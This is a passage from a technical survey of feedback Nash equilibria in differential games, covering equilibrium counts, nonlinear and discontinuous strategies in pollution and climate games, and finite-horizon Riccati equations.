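There are usually more equilibria when the state grows faster, but not always. With three players and σ = (9, 8.7, 8.65), the number of equilibria rises from one to three as a increases, drops back to one, and then rises again. Adding players often makes uniqueness more likely. With two identical regulators in the example, the equilibrium is unique up to a = 1, and with three, up to a = √3 ≈ 1.73. Engwerda proves that if the σ_i of successive new players approach a positive limit, each additional player eventually widens the range of a with a unique equilibrium.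 New players who hardly care about the state, or can hardly move it, may not have this effect.

One way to select among multiple equilibria is to choose the one with the lowest total cost. With two players, this rule always leaves exactly one equilibrium, and in the example it selects the one with equal gains. With three players, it can leave more than one. For σ = (9, 8, 5) and all s_i equal to 1, Engwerda finds a value of a near 6.5 at which two different equilibria have the lowest total cost. The total cost in such games is ½(a + m)x₀², so equilibria with the same decay rate m have the same total cost, however they divide the control effort among the players.

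Later work covers weights q_i that are zero or negative. *Properties of feedback Nash equilibria in scalar LQ differential games* (2016) fully describes when a game with one state has no equilibrium, one, or several. For example, if no player cares about the state (q_i = 0) and the state stays constant without control (a = 0), the game has no equilibrium when the players' rules must bring the state to zero. This is because, whatever the total effort, some player could do better by contributing slightly less. *A Numerical Algorithm to find All Scalar Feedback Nash Equilibria* (2013) computes every solution of the Riccati equations for a given game with one state.

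These counts include only linear rules. Bressan and Nguyen find that the discounted game with one state generally has either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many, because nonlinear rules can form equilibria too, as the next section explains.

### Games in separate periods

Many applications use discrete time, with x(k + 1) = a·x(k) + b₁u₁(k) + … + b_N u_N(k). Without control, the state shrinks if |a| < 1. The equilibrium equations are harder to solve than in continuous time because one player's action changes how much another player's action in the same period matters. Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam (2024) point out in *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* that the equations are cubic instead of quadratic, and that each player's gain depends directly on everyone else's.

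The number of equilibria is nevertheless much the same as in continuous time. Nortmann and colleagues find 2^N − 1 equilibria if |a| is large enough, and exactly one if |a| < 1 and no player's weight on the state is negative. If all these weights are zero and |a| = 1, there is none. The results differ more when some players have a negative weight on the state, meaning that they benefit from deviations. In continuous time, the equilibrium is still unique if the state shrinks fast enough without control, but in discrete time this holds only under further conditions.

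For two players with positive weights, Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games*, prove that there is at least one equilibrium and at most three. They reduce the two players' conditions to a single fifth-degree polynomial in one player's gain. Every equilibrium is a root of this polynomial, so a standard root-finder locates them all. If the polynomial's discriminant, a number computed from its coefficients, is negative, the equilibrium is unique, and if it is zero, there are at most two. Salizzoni et al. tried the same reduction for three players, but their algebra software did not finish.

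Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon avoid this obstacle in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria* by going through the 2^N high-low assignments one at a time and solving one equation for each. In their experiments with seven players, the number of equilibria ranged from 1 to the maximum of 127 and was largest when the players had similar costs. With seven identical players who cared strongly about the state (σ = 2), they found one equilibrium at a = 6.67, 15 at a = 8.06, 57 at a = 9.44 and 127 at a = 10.83. The number jumps because identical players are interchangeable, so if an equilibrium exists in which one player has a different gain from the other six, any of the seven can be that player.

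### Equilibria that do not stabilise the state

With a discount rate r, the left side of the HJB equation is rV, which changes the Riccati equations only by replacing a with a − r/2. In the example, the unequal equilibria exist only if 2 − r/2 > 1, so they disappear once r reaches 2.

However, a finite discounted cost no longer implies that the state goes to zero. When r = 4, a − r/2 = 0 and the only linear equilibrium has gain 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 for each player. The state then follows ẋ = (2 − 1.155)x and grows at rate 0.845. Each player's total cost is still finite, because the running cost grows at twice that rate, 1.69, while the discount factor shrinks at rate 4. Neither player can lower their cost by deviating alone, even though the temperature they are regulating moves further and further from its target.

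Cavalagli and colleagues show how common such equilibria can be in discrete time. Let γ be the weight of next period's cost relative to this period's. The total cost is finite as long as the state grows by a factor smaller than 1/√γ per period, which is greater than 1 if γ < 1. In one game with seven players and a = 5, they found 90 equilibria at γ = 0.3, and the state went to zero in 7 of them. At γ = 0.5 it did so in 94 of 119, and from γ = 0.6 upwards in all of them. They prove that every equilibrium stabilises the state if all the σ_i are greater than (1 − γ)²/(4γ²). This bound is only about 0.003 for γ = 0.9, so equilibria that fail to stabilise the state are rare when players are patient.

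Some definitions of equilibrium exclude unstable outcomes by letting players use, or deviate to, only rules that bring the state to zero. Engwerda, van den Broek and Schumacher (2000), in *Feedback Nash equilibria in uncertain infinite time horizon differential games*, make this restriction and stress that it matters, citing a 1976 example by Mageirou in which a player could lower their cost by deviating to a rule that lets the state grow without bound.

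A small change to the regulation example has the same effect. Suppose player 1 does not care about the state at all (q₁ = 0), while player 2 still does. The gains 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2 solve the Riccati equations, and the state decays at the rate 1. Each player's rule is the best reply to the other's among rules that bring the state to zero. But player 1 incurs a cost of x₀² for no benefit, and could reduce it to zero by making no effort. The state would then grow forever, raising player 2's cost. The two rules are therefore not an equilibrium if player 1 may stop. The original example avoids the problem because both players care about the state, so any plan that does not bring it to zero has an infinite cost.

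### Several states

With several state variables, x is a vector, the dynamics are ẋ = Ax + B₁u₁ + … + B_N u_N, and player i's running cost is xᵀQ_i x + u_iᵀR_i u_i, up to a factor of ½. The same guess works, with a symmetric matrix X_i in place of the number p_i. The Riccati equations become

Q_i + X_i S_i X_i + X_i A_cl + A_clᵀ X_i = 0,

where S_i = B_i R_i⁻¹ B_iᵀ and A_cl = A − S₁X₁ − … − S_N X_N. The matrix A_cl describes how the state moves when everyone follows the rules u_i = −R_i⁻¹B_iᵀX_i x. Engwerda and colleagues prove that the solutions for which A_cl brings every state to zero are exactly the equilibria in stabilising linear rules. The method therefore carries over in full, but solving the equations is much harder. Two players and three states already give twelve quadratic equations in twelve unknowns.

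The counting argument does not carry over to games with several state variables, because it relied on a single decay rate m that every player shares, and a state with several components can decay at different rates in different directions. According to Salizzoni and colleagues, earlier work proved that these games can have zero, one, or several equilibria.

Two independent copies of the regulation example show that there can be infinitely many stationary equilibria. Let the state be a point (x, y) in the plane, let each player push it in any direction, and let costs depend on the squared distance from the origin and the squared size of the push. Motion along one axis doesn't affect the other, so it is an equilibrium for the players to use equal gains along the x axis while one uses 3.732 and the other 0.268 along the y axis. Rotating the axes doesn't change the game, so the same gains along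 any other pair of perpendicular axes also form an equilibrium, and different pairs give different rules.

*On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of rotation in a discrete-time game with four players and three states. The example is surprising because the state shrinks without any control, which guarantees a unique solution in the simpler games above. It doesn't here because each player also bears some of the cost of the others' efforts. The paper builds the example from a two-player game in which each player bears five times as much of the cost of the rival's effort as of their own. That game has two stable solutions even with only one state. In one, the players barely act. In the other, both work hard to shrink the state, because a larger state would make the rival exert more effort, and they would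 bear most of the cost. The costs in the two solutions differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

Huang and colleagues also give parameter conditions under which a step-by-step calculation starting from zero converges to one particular equilibrium. Their example satisfies these conditions, so the conditions guarantee that the calculation finds an equilibrium but not that it is unique. The conditions are also restrictive, since the state must shrink without control and the players can have only limited influence on it. No comparable general rule gives the number of equilibria in games with several states where the uncontrolled state grows, as in the regulation example.

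## Finding nonlinear stationary equilibria

Guessing that the value functions are quadratic, as in the previous section, can produce only linear rules. For games with one state variable, a more general method is to treat the rule φ(x) as the unknown and derive a differential equation for it. This equation usually has infinitely many solutions, and in many games, including linear-quadratic ones, a range of them are equilibria.

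### A differential equation for the rule

The usual example is a pollution game that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw studied in 1992 and Dockner and Long in 1993. Two countries emit u₁ and u₂ into a shared atmosphere, and the stock of pollution follows

ẋ = u₁ + u₂ − δx,

where δ is the rate of natural decay. Country i receives u_i − ½u_i² − ½x² per unit of time, discounted at the rate r. Its own emissions benefit it up to u_i = 1, and the stock harms both countries. Emissions cannot be negative.

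Suppose both countries follow the same rule φ. The HJB equation is

rV = max over u of { u − ½u² − ½x² + V′(x)·(u + φ(x) − δx) }.

As long as emissions are positive, the maximum is at u = 1 + V′. In equilibrium u equals φ, so V′ = φ − 1. Substituting this gives

rV = (3/2)φ² − (1 + δx)φ + δx − ½x².

Differentiating both sides with respect to x and replacing V′ by φ − 1 once more leaves

(3φ − 1 − δx)·φ′ = (r + δ)(φ − 1) + x.

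The equation no longer contains the value function, so the only unknown is the rule. With N countries, the right side stays the same and the bracket becomes (2N − 1)φ − (N − 1) − δx.

Picking out one solution of a differential equation of this kind requires a known value of φ. In a game with an end date, the final payoff gives that value, but a game with no end date has only the condition on the distant future. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán point out in *Selection of a Markov perfect Nash equilibrium* that every solution under which the stock converges meets this condition, so it does not determine a unique solution.

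Discounting is essential here. The regulation example has none, so the left side of the HJB equation, rV, is zero. For a shared rule, the equation then allows only the two values found earlier at each x, 1.549x and −0.215x, with no constant left to choose. A continuous equilibrium rule in that game can be nonlinear only if it switches at x = 0 from one of the three linear equilibria to another.

### The family of solutions in an example

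Let r = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 in the pollution game, so that

(3φ − 1 − 0.2x)·φ′ = 0.3(φ − 1) + x.

Two straight lines solve this equation, φ = 0.444 − 0.5x and φ = 0.216 + 0.667x. They cross at x = 0.196, where both sides of the equation are zero. All other solutions are curves. A curve normally becomes vertical and turns back where the bracket on the left is zero, so it cannot continue as a function of x.

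The linear equilibrium is the falling line, with emissions set to zero where the line would be negative. It brings the stock to 0.741, compared with 0.148 if the two countries maximised their joint payoff. When one country emits more, the stock rises and the other emits less. This offsets part of the harm, so each country has a reason to emit more than it otherwise would.

The curves that start at x = 0 with emissions between 0 and 0.216 are all equilibria, with steady states between 0.39 and 0.741. Along each curve, emissions first rise with the stock and then fall to zero. The curve with no emissions at x = 0 has the lowest steady state. For a stock just below that steady state, extra pollution from one country makes the other cut back much less than in the linear equilibrium, so emitting harms a country more.

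### Rules that cover only some states

Tsutsui and Mino first used this method in 1990, for two firms whose output gradually moves a sticky price. Besides the linear equilibrium, they found a continuum of nonlinear ones. Dockner and Long then applied the method to pollution and argued that climate talks could help countries settle on one of the better equilibria, which no country would then want to leave on its own.

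For each solution, however, Tsutsui and Mino considered only the states where it prescribed an interior action, and they compared only deviations that kept the state in that range. Rowat (2007), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, objected that a player must also consider deviations that take the state out of the range, where the rules and payoffs are undefined.

One curve in the example has a stable steady state at 0.25, much closer to the cooperative level of 0.148 than any continuous equilibrium gets. It seems to work well for stocks above 0.142, but below that it prescribes emissions too low to offset natural decay, and below about 0.07 it prescribes none. A country would start emitting in a nearly clean atmosphere, because a small amount of emissions brings a benefit of almost 1 per unit and does almost no lasting harm. The curve is therefore not an equilibrium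 on the full range of stocks, and restricting it to stocks above 0.142 only hides the problem.

One response is to change the game so that a player suffers an infinite loss if the state leaves the interval. Bressan and Nguyen show that a solution on the interval is then a proper equilibrium if the rules also lead to a single stable rest point inside it. This penalty is reasonable if the state cannot leave the interval anyway, as with a market share between 0 and 1, but a country can let the pollution stock fall below 0.142.

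Rowat instead accepts only rules that cover every state. In the units used here, his condition for a continuum of nonlinear equilibria is

(r + δ)(2r + δ) < 1.

The left side is 0.12 in the example. The condition holds exactly when the rising line starts above zero at x = 0, which leaves room for the curves below it. It is easier to meet when players are patient, and Rowat compares this with the folk theorem, the result that patient players in repeated games can sustain efficient outcomes. But if the stock decays faster than δ = 1, the condition fails even as players become perfectly patient (r approaches zero). The nonlinear equilibria also depend on the lower limits on emissions and the stock. Without those limits, only the linear equilibrium would remain.

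Rowat also had to deal with infinite losses. In his version of the game, emissions have no upper limit, so each country can emit so much that the other's payoff is minus infinity. If both do this, neither can improve its total by changing its own plan, so the pair of plans would count as an equilibrium. He therefore compares plans by the "catching up" criterion, which uses the payoffs accumulated up to each date. A plan is optimal if, for every alternative and every positive margin, however small, there is a date after which its accumulated payoff is never behind the alternative's by more than that margin.

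Dockner and Wagener (2014) made it easier to follow solutions past the points where they turn back. They replaced the single equation by two, one for the state and one for its shadow price V′, both driven by an artificial variable s. In the pollution game V′ is φ − 1, so the same curves solve

dx/ds = 3φ − 1 − δx and dφ/ds = (r + δ)(φ − 1) + x.

Curves that turn back cause no difficulty in this form. The two lines cross at a saddle point, so only two solutions pass through it. The method also works when payoffs are not quadratic. Dockner and Wagener allowed rules to jump, but their conditions for a valid jump were too narrow and missed the equilibria with the best steady states, according to Jaakkola and Wagener (2020) in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*.

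### What happens at a jump

Jumps are hard to avoid, because the best reply to a smooth rule can jump. Suppose a country's rivals emit little at low stocks and much more at high ones. At some stock, the country may be indifferent between helping to bring the stock down and letting it rise to a high steady state. It then cuts its emissions just below that stock and emits freely just above it. Jaakkola and Wagener therefore allow every rule that is smooth apart from a finite number of jumps, and define the path and the payoffs for every combination of such rules.

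The difficult case is a jump at which the state rises from below and falls from above. Suppose the rules imply ẋ = 2 just below a state x̄ and ẋ = −1 just above it. The state has to stay at x̄, although neither rule prescribes ẋ = 0 there. Jaakkola and Wagener imagine that the state bounces between two points very close to x̄. It covers the same distance in both directions but rises twice as fast as it falls, so it spends one third of the time under the lower rule and two thirds under the upper one. As the two points move together, the path becomes a constant x̄, and a player's payoff per unit of time is one third of the payoff from the lower action plus two thirds of the payoff from the upper action. In general, the share of time under the lower rule is

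μ = |f₊| / (|f₋| + |f₊|),

where f₋ and f₊ are the rates of change just below and just above the jump. Such paths are known as Filippov solutions.

If the state moves away from x̄ on both sides, several paths can start there. Jaakkola and Wagener then assign each player the highest payoff that any of these paths offers.

Their first theorem is the result mentioned earlier, that almost every combination of rivals' rules has exactly one stationary best reply. The exceptions are negligible in much the same way as an event of probability zero. The best reply does at least as well as any path of actions the player could choose. The theorem assumes that the players' actions add up in the equation for ẋ, that no player benefits from a larger state, and that each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action.

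The concavity assumption cannot simply be dropped. Jaakkola and Wagener construct a three-player game in which each player's payoff rises with the square of their own action. At one state, player 1 wants to take the highest action while the rivals' rules hold the state in place. No stationary rule produces this, because player 1's rule jumps at the same state and the definition of payoffs mixes the rule's two actions there.

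### Testing whether a rule is a best reply

Away from jumps, a best reply has to satisfy the usual maximum condition from the HJB equation. This is not sufficient when rules jump, so Jaakkola and Wagener add four requirements. Together, the five are necessary and sufficient for almost every combination of rivals' rules:

- The action maximises the right side of the HJB equation wherever the value function is differentiable.
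- The value falls as the state rises, since the state is harmful.
- The value itself can jump only where rivals' rules jump, and only if the player cannot push the state back from the bad side to the good side.
- At a jump, the value is at least as high as the best payoff from holding the state there forever.
- If the state moves towards a jump from both sides, the value function has no kink there.

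In a symmetric equilibrium, the first requirement becomes the differential equation for φ, with separate conditions where emissions are at their limits. The last requirement implies that the common rule cannot jump at a point that the state approaches from both sides. V has no kink there, so V′ is the same on both sides, and so is the best action. The infinitely fast switching in the definition of payoffs therefore never occurs in a symmetric equilibrium.

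These conditions make it possible to sustain the cooperative steady state in the two-country example. Below a stock of 0.148, each country emits about 0.67. When the stock reaches 0.148, each cuts its emissions to 0.015, which exactly offsets decay. Above 0.148, the countries follow the solution curve that starts from this point and emit slightly more than decay removes, so the stock would drift up to 0.244.

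The figure of 0.67 follows from the formula for rV above, because the value must be the same on both sides of the jump. The formula is quadratic in φ with its minimum at (1 + 0.2x)/3, or 0.343 at this stock, so the levels 0.015 and 0.67 give the same value because they are equally far from the minimum.

Neither country gains by moving the stock away from 0.148. Emitting one more unit gains 0.985, but it starts the drift to a more polluted atmosphere, which causes a loss of exactly 0.985. Emitting one unit less loses 0.985 and gains only about 0.33, because both countries would immediately use up the reduction. From a clean atmosphere, each country's total payoff is −1.48 in the linear equilibrium, 0.09 with the jump and 0.11 under full cooperation. The payoff with the jump is slightly below the cooperative one because the countries emit too fast at first. Cooperating countries would start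 at 0.145 each and approach 0.148 gradually.

### The climate application

Jaakkola and Wagener apply the conditions to a climate model with five equal powers, a discount rate of 1.5% a year and a carbon stock that decays by 0.1% a year. The stock starts at 0.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. Full cooperation would raise it to 1.0 trillion and the linear equilibrium to about 3.7 trillion. For these parameters, the linear equilibrium is the only symmetric one with a continuous rule, because the counterpart of Rowat's condition fails.

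With jumps allowed, there are infinitely many symmetric equilibria. Jaakkola and Wagener identify the region of stocks and emissions that an equilibrium with a continuous value function can pass through, and show that at least one passes through every point in it. In the best equilibrium from today's stock, each power emits heavily until the stock reaches 0.61 trillion tonnes after 13 years. Each then cuts its emissions to 0.12 billion tonnes a year, compared with 2 billion if it ignored climate damage.

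The linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the welfare gain that full cooperation would bring over ignoring the damage. The best equilibria achieve between 80% and 100% of it, depending on the starting stock. Moving from the linear equilibrium to the best one closes between 50% and 100% of the gap to full cooperation. For any starting stock, every symmetric equilibrium with a continuous value function is at least as good for all countries as the linear one, so the linear equilibrium, which most earlier work examined, is the worst of this group.

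Some equilibria outside this group are even worse at high stocks. If all the other countries emit heavily above some critical stock, no single country can bring the stock back down, and its best response is to emit heavily too. The value then drops abruptly at the critical stock. No equilibrium is best from every starting stock, so the rule countries would want to coordinate on depends on the initial level of pollution.

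Jaakkola and Wagener take these results as a reason to see climate negotiations as a choice among equilibria. That reading depends on a threat the countries might not carry out. If the stock rose slightly above its intended level, every country would prefer a new agreement to letting the stock drift as the rules prescribe, and expecting a new agreement would weaken the incentive to comply. The model also lets emissions fall by more than 90% overnight. If it included adjustment costs, each country's current emissions would become a state variable, and the theorems cover only one state variable. They also cover only rules that don't depend on the date, and they fully describe only symmetric equilibria with finitely many jumps.

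### When the players differ

When the two players differ, differentiating the HJB equations gives two linked differential equations for V₁′ and V₂′. Bressan and Nguyen study them for discounted games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, starting from a linear equilibrium. The determinant of the system now has the same role as the bracket 3φ − 1 − δx. If the determinant is nonzero along the whole linear equilibrium, slightly different starting values of V₁′ and V₂′ also give solutions, so there are infinitely many. If it is zero at two states, a smooth solution can pass through these states only along special curves, which leaves one solution or a family, depending on the parameters.

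Bressan and Nguyen give four examples with ẋ = 3x + u₁ + u₂. Player i's cost is the one listed in the table plus a control cost of ½u_i².

| Cost of the state for player 1 | Cost of the state for player 2 | Discount rate | Smooth solutions near the linear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25x² + 3x | 25x² − 3x | 1 | Infinitely many, with two free constants |
| 25x² + 13x | 25x² + 13x | 1 | One |
| 4x² + 7x | 4x² + 7x | 4 | Infinitely many, with one free constant |
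| 4x² − 3x | 4x² + 3x | 4 | Infinitely many, with two free constants |

The first two games differ only in the linear terms. In the first, the players want to hold the state at slightly different values, −0.06 and 0.06, and this small disagreement produces infinitely many solutions. In the second, both want it at −0.26, and the solution is unique. These numbers of solutions apply to any sufficiently large bounded range of states. A further condition ensures that nearby solutions extend to all states. It is harder to meet at high discount rates, and the first two games meet it, but the two with a discount rate of 4 do not.

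These cases explain why a linear-quadratic game has either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many, apart from exceptional parameter values. The three linear equilibria of the regulation example don't contradict this result, because its assumptions exclude that example. If a discount rate r is added, the example satisfies the assumptions only when r is between 2 and 4, and the two unequal equilibria don't exist in that range. When the result gives a single equilibrium, it counts only smooth rules. The climate model has one continuous symmetric equilibrium and infinitely many with jumps.

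They mainly wanted to find out whether linear-quadratic games are reliable approximations, given that real costs are never exactly quadratic. They prove that adding small nonlinear terms to the dynamics and the costs gives a game with an equilibrium close to each one they found in the original game. This is reassuring for applied work with one state variable and an infinite horizon. For games that end at a fixed date, the corresponding equations can be ill-posed, as the next section explains.

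*Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* deals with costs that are close to linear in the state, with ẋ = u₁ + u₂ and a discount rate of 1. If both players' costs rise with the state, an equilibrium exists, and it is unique among the admissible solutions if the slopes of the costs vary little. If one player's cost rises exactly as fast as the other's falls, there can be infinitely many equilibria. If one rises and the other falls at rates that are not nearly equal, the equilibrium is again unique under some further assumptions.

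A solution is admissible in this sense if the value functions grow at most linearly and their slopes jump only at states that the path approaches from neither side. An example shows why such conditions are necessary. Suppose the players' costs depend only on their controls, so using no control is optimal. The equations still have a solution in which player 1's total cost is −½(1 − |x|)² for states between −1 and 1. This is impossible because running costs are never negative. The condition on jumps excludes this solution because the slope jumps at x = 0, which the path approaches from both sides. The same condition excludes the jump at 0.148 in the pollution example, which the stock approaches from below, so uniqueness among admissible solutions does not rule out equilibria of that kind.

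### Choosing one equilibrium

The differential equation for φ exists only because time is continuous. If the players act at intervals of length h, the state moves a finite distance in each period, and the HJB equation becomes

V(x) = max over u of { h·L + (1 − rh)·V(x + h·f) }.

This links the value in one state to the value in another state some distance away, so one cannot solve it locally and join the pieces. Jaakkola and Wagener think this is why it is difficult to find all equilibria of such games in discrete time. It also gives reason to hope that the discrete game has fewer equilibria, and that one of them is singled out as h shrinks to zero.

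De Frutos and colleagues prove a weaker result. For any small ε, an equilibrium of the discrete game with step h is an ε-equilibrium of the original game if h is small enough, so no player can gain more than ε by deviating. If the discount rate is also high relative to how strongly the dynamics react to the state, the possible gain shrinks at least in proportion to h. They computed decision rules for a pollution game with two countries and two separate stocks, using steps from 1/4 down to 1/32, and the error in the rules fell roughly in proportion to the step.

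This justifies using small steps to approximate an equilibrium, but it does not establish that all discrete equilibria converge to the same one. The proof also requires a common limit on how steeply the rules can change, so it does not cover rules with jumps. Discrete games can also have several equilibria, including up to 2^N − 1 linear ones, as the previous section showed. In practice, the algorithm often determines which equilibrium is found. De Frutos and colleagues use a version of value iteration, which starts from a guess for V and applies the equation repeatedly. Each repetition adds one period to a game that ends with the guessed value as its final payoff, so this amounts to lengthening a finite horizon.

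De Frutos and Martín-Herrán propose a different way to choose an equilibrium of the pollution game when the countries cannot talk beforehand. In continuous time, a pair of first emission levels determines a pair of equilibrium rules, symmetric or not. They therefore let each country choose its first level independently, from the range that leads to continuous rules for all states. In the example above, if the stock starts below 0.39, each country does best by choosing the highest level, whatever the other chooses. Both then follow the rising line until it crosses the falling one, and then follow the falling line, which leads to a stock of 0.741. From this start, this equilibrium gives the lowest payoff of all the symmetric equilibria in the range. An earlier promise to play the best one would not hold, because each country would gain by choosing a higher first level. If the stock starts above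 0.741, both choose the lowest level, and the stock falls to 0.39.

This proposal's weakness is that, after the first moment, both countries have to switch to the pair of rules that their first choices together determine, although neither knew the other's choice when making its own. A country that expected its neighbour to keep to the agreed rule would have no reason to switch.

In 1977, Başar proposed another criterion for linear-quadratic games, which selects the equilibrium that remains when small random shocks disturb the state. De Frutos and Martín-Herrán also cite a 2017 study of how people play a two-player common-resource game by Tasneem and colleagues, who found that one cannot dismiss the nonlinear equilibria as behaviourally irrelevant.

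## Games that end at a fixed date

In a game with a known end date, a rule that depends only on the state is usually not a best reply. Suppose two firms sell a product that both will withdraw on 31 December. A customer won in January brings in revenue for almost a year, and one won in December for a few days. A firm with 30% of the market in both months should therefore advertise more in January, although the dynamics and the costs are also the same.

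### Time to go instead of the date

When a game ends at a fixed date T, the clock argument for endless games has to account for the time left, τ = T − t. A game that starts in state x at date t is identical to one that starts in x at date 0 and ends at date τ, so the date matters only through τ. If each length of game has exactly one equilibrium, its rules have the form φ(τ, x), and the players follow the same rules in the last three years of a ten-year game as in a three-year game.

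Written with τ, the HJB equation for a player who maximises becomes

rV_i + ∂V_i/∂τ = max over u_i of { L_i + (∂V_i/∂x) · f }, with V_i(0, x) = S_i(x).

At τ = 0, when no time remains, the value is the final payoff. A single calculation, working backwards from there, gives the value for every horizon.

### The differential Riccati equations

Let the two regulators of the running example stop at date T, and let player i pay an additional ½c_i x(T)² at the end. The terminal weight c_i can be zero. As before, doubling the state quadruples the cost, so V_i = ½h_i(τ)x² is a reasonable guess, where h_i now changes with the time to go. Player 1's HJB equation becomes

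½h₁′x² = min over u₁ of { ½x² + ½u₁² + h₁x·(2x − u₁ − h₂x) },

where the prime stands for the derivative with respect to τ. The minimum is at u₁ = h₁x. Substituting it and dividing by ½x² gives the first of the following equations, and the same steps for player 2 give the other:

h₁′ = 1 + 4h₁ − h₁² − 2h₁h₂,
h₂′ = 1 + 4h₂ − h₂² − 2h₁h₂,

with h₁(0) = c₁ and h₂(0) = c₂. These are the differential Riccati equations. Setting the left sides to zero gives back the algebraic equations of the endless game. With several state variables, the derivative of each matrix X_i equals the left side of the matrix equation from the section on linear-quadratic games. A discount rate r again replaces a with a − r/2.

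The right sides are quadratic, so a solution could grow to infinity in finite time, and Bressan therefore guarantees a solution only for dates close enough to the end. Cartigny and Michel (2002), in *On the Selection of one Feedback Nash Equilibrium in Discounted Linear-Quadratic Games*, rule out such growth for two players, one state and positive cost weights. When a gain is zero, its derivative is positive, so it can't become negative. The term −2h₁h₂ only slows growth, so each gain rises more slowly than a lone regulator's would and stays below the lone regulator's long-run gain (4.236 in the example). Every game of this kind with a fixed end date therefore has an equilibrium in linear rules.

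### The example without a terminal cost

With c₁ = c₂ = 0, the two equations and their starting values are identical, so both gains follow

h′ = 1 + 4h − 3h², with h(0) = 0.

The solution is

h(τ) = 1.549 · (1 − E) / (1 + 7.194E), with E = exp(−5.2915τ).

The gain is 0.12 with 0.1 units of time left, 0.95 with 0.5 left, 1.49 with 1 left and 1.548 with 2 left. In the endless game's symmetric equilibrium, it is 1.549. E shrinks by a factor of about 200 with each additional unit of time left, so in a game of length 20, the gain rounded to two decimals is constant for more than 18 units and changes only near the end.

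The last phase still changes the path of the state. The players hold the state constant only if their gains add up to 2, and in the last 0.52 units of time the gains add up to less than 2. In a game of length 5 that starts at x = 1, the state falls to about 0.009 and then rises to 0.017 by the end. The players allow this rise because a brief deviation does them little harm.

The end date also lowers the cost of being in a given state. From x = 1, each player's remaining cost is 0.476 with 0.5 units of time left, 0.743 with 1 unit left, and 0.774 if the game has no end date.

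### Terminal costs that keep the rule constant

If both terminal weights equal 1.549, the right sides of the Riccati equations are zero and the gains stay constant. The players then use the stationary rule u_i = 1.549x throughout the game, despite the fixed end date. With c₁ = 3.732 and c₂ = 0.268, they play the stationary equilibrium in which player 1 works harder. Swapping these two weights gives the remaining stationary equilibrium.

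The same holds outside linear-quadratic games. If V_i(x) is player i's value function in a stationary equilibrium, and the final payoff is S_i(x) = V_i(x), then V_i satisfies both the HJB equation and its condition at τ = 0, with a time derivative of zero throughout. In the pollution game of the previous section, any of the infinitely many nonlinear equilibria is also an equilibrium of the finite game if each country receives its continuation value in that equilibrium at date T. Similarly, a firm's owner who can sell it at T for exactly what continuing would be worth to them has no reason to run it differently in the last month.

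This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Buratto's problem with the payoff x·u shows.

### Which equilibrium a long game approaches

A finite game with given terminal weights has one equilibrium in linear rules, while the infinite-horizon example has three. As the horizon grows, the gains at the start of the game can approach only one of these three. Weeren, Schumacher and Engwerda found in *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games* that the outcome depends strongly on the terminal weights.

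The example shows how strongly. Subtracting one Riccati equation from the other gives

(h₂ − h₁)′ = (h₂ − h₁)(4 − h₁ − h₂).

If the gains are equal at the end, they are equal throughout, and they approach 1.549 as the time to go increases. But any difference between them grows with the time to go as long as they add up to less than 4. In the symmetric equilibrium they add up to 3.097, so a small difference grows at the rate 0.903, or about 2.5-fold per unit of time to go. It stops growing when the sum reaches 4, as it does in the two unequal equilibria. The table compares c₁ = c₂ = 0 with c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 0.01.

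| Time to go | Both players' gain if c₁ = c₂ = 0 | Player 1's gain if c₂ = 0.01 | Player 2's gain if c₂ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 1.55 | 0.27 | 3.73 |

At the end, player 2 cares slightly more about the state and works slightly harder. Just before that, player 1 anticipates this and does a little less, which gives player 2 a reason to do more, and this repeats backwards through the game. In a game of length 8 that starts at x = 1, the terminal cost raises player 2's total cost from 0.77 to about 1.86, although the terminal cost itself is negligible.

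Each time c₂ shrinks by a factor of ten, the game has to be about 2.6 units longer for the gains to separate as much. The order of the limits therefore matters. For a fixed horizon, the gains become equal as c₂ goes to zero, but for any fixed c₂ above zero, they approach the unequal equilibrium as the horizon grows.

Cartigny and Michel propose selecting one equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game by setting the terminal weights to zero in the finite game and letting the end date go to infinity. Economists often use an infinite horizon because they don't know when the game will end, so the infinite-horizon game should resemble a long finite one, and nothing in it suggests a penalty at the end. Cartigny and Michel prove that the limit exists for every two-player game with one state and positive weights. If the players' control costs differ, the limit is an equilibrium in which the player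 with the lower cost works harder, which is easy to interpret. Small changes in the terminal weights do not alter this limit.

They concede that the symmetric case is fragile, because there the limit is robust only to perturbations that affect both players equally. They answer that unequal end penalties have no place in the finite games they consider. But a small difference in the costs of the game itself has the same effect. In the example with both terminal weights zero, the limit gains are 1.549 for both players if their costs are exactly equal, but 0.27 for player 1 and 3.74 for player 2 if player 2's control cost is 1% lower. The selected equilibrium thus jumps when one player's cost changes by an arbitrarily small amount. Real players are never exactly identical, so in a game like this one, the criterion almost always selects very unequal efforts, and differences that the players may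 not be able to measure determine which player exerts more effort.

The criterion is better justified when the endless game has only one linear equilibrium, because the terminal weights then affect only the last part of a long game. In the example, this is so if the discount rate is at least 2. Cartigny and Michel note a different oddity, that with discounting the selected equilibrium may let the state grow without limit, as in the earlier case with r = 4. In every finite game without a terminal cost, the marginal cost of the state is zero at the end date, yet along the path of the limiting equilibrium the marginal cost V′(x) = 0.577x increases forever.

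### When the limit does not solve the endless game

Convergence is not guaranteed if players' costs include their rivals' efforts. Papavassilopoulos and Olsder (1984), in *On the Linear-Quadratic, Closed-Loop, No-Memory Nash Game*, study games in which each player pays for their own effort and gains from the rival's, so player i minimises ∫(q_i x² + u_i² − u_j²) dt. The sum and the difference of the two gains then follow separate equations. With the dynamics of the running example, the sum approaches a constant, while the difference D = h₁ − h₂ follows

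D′ = 4D + q₁ − q₂.

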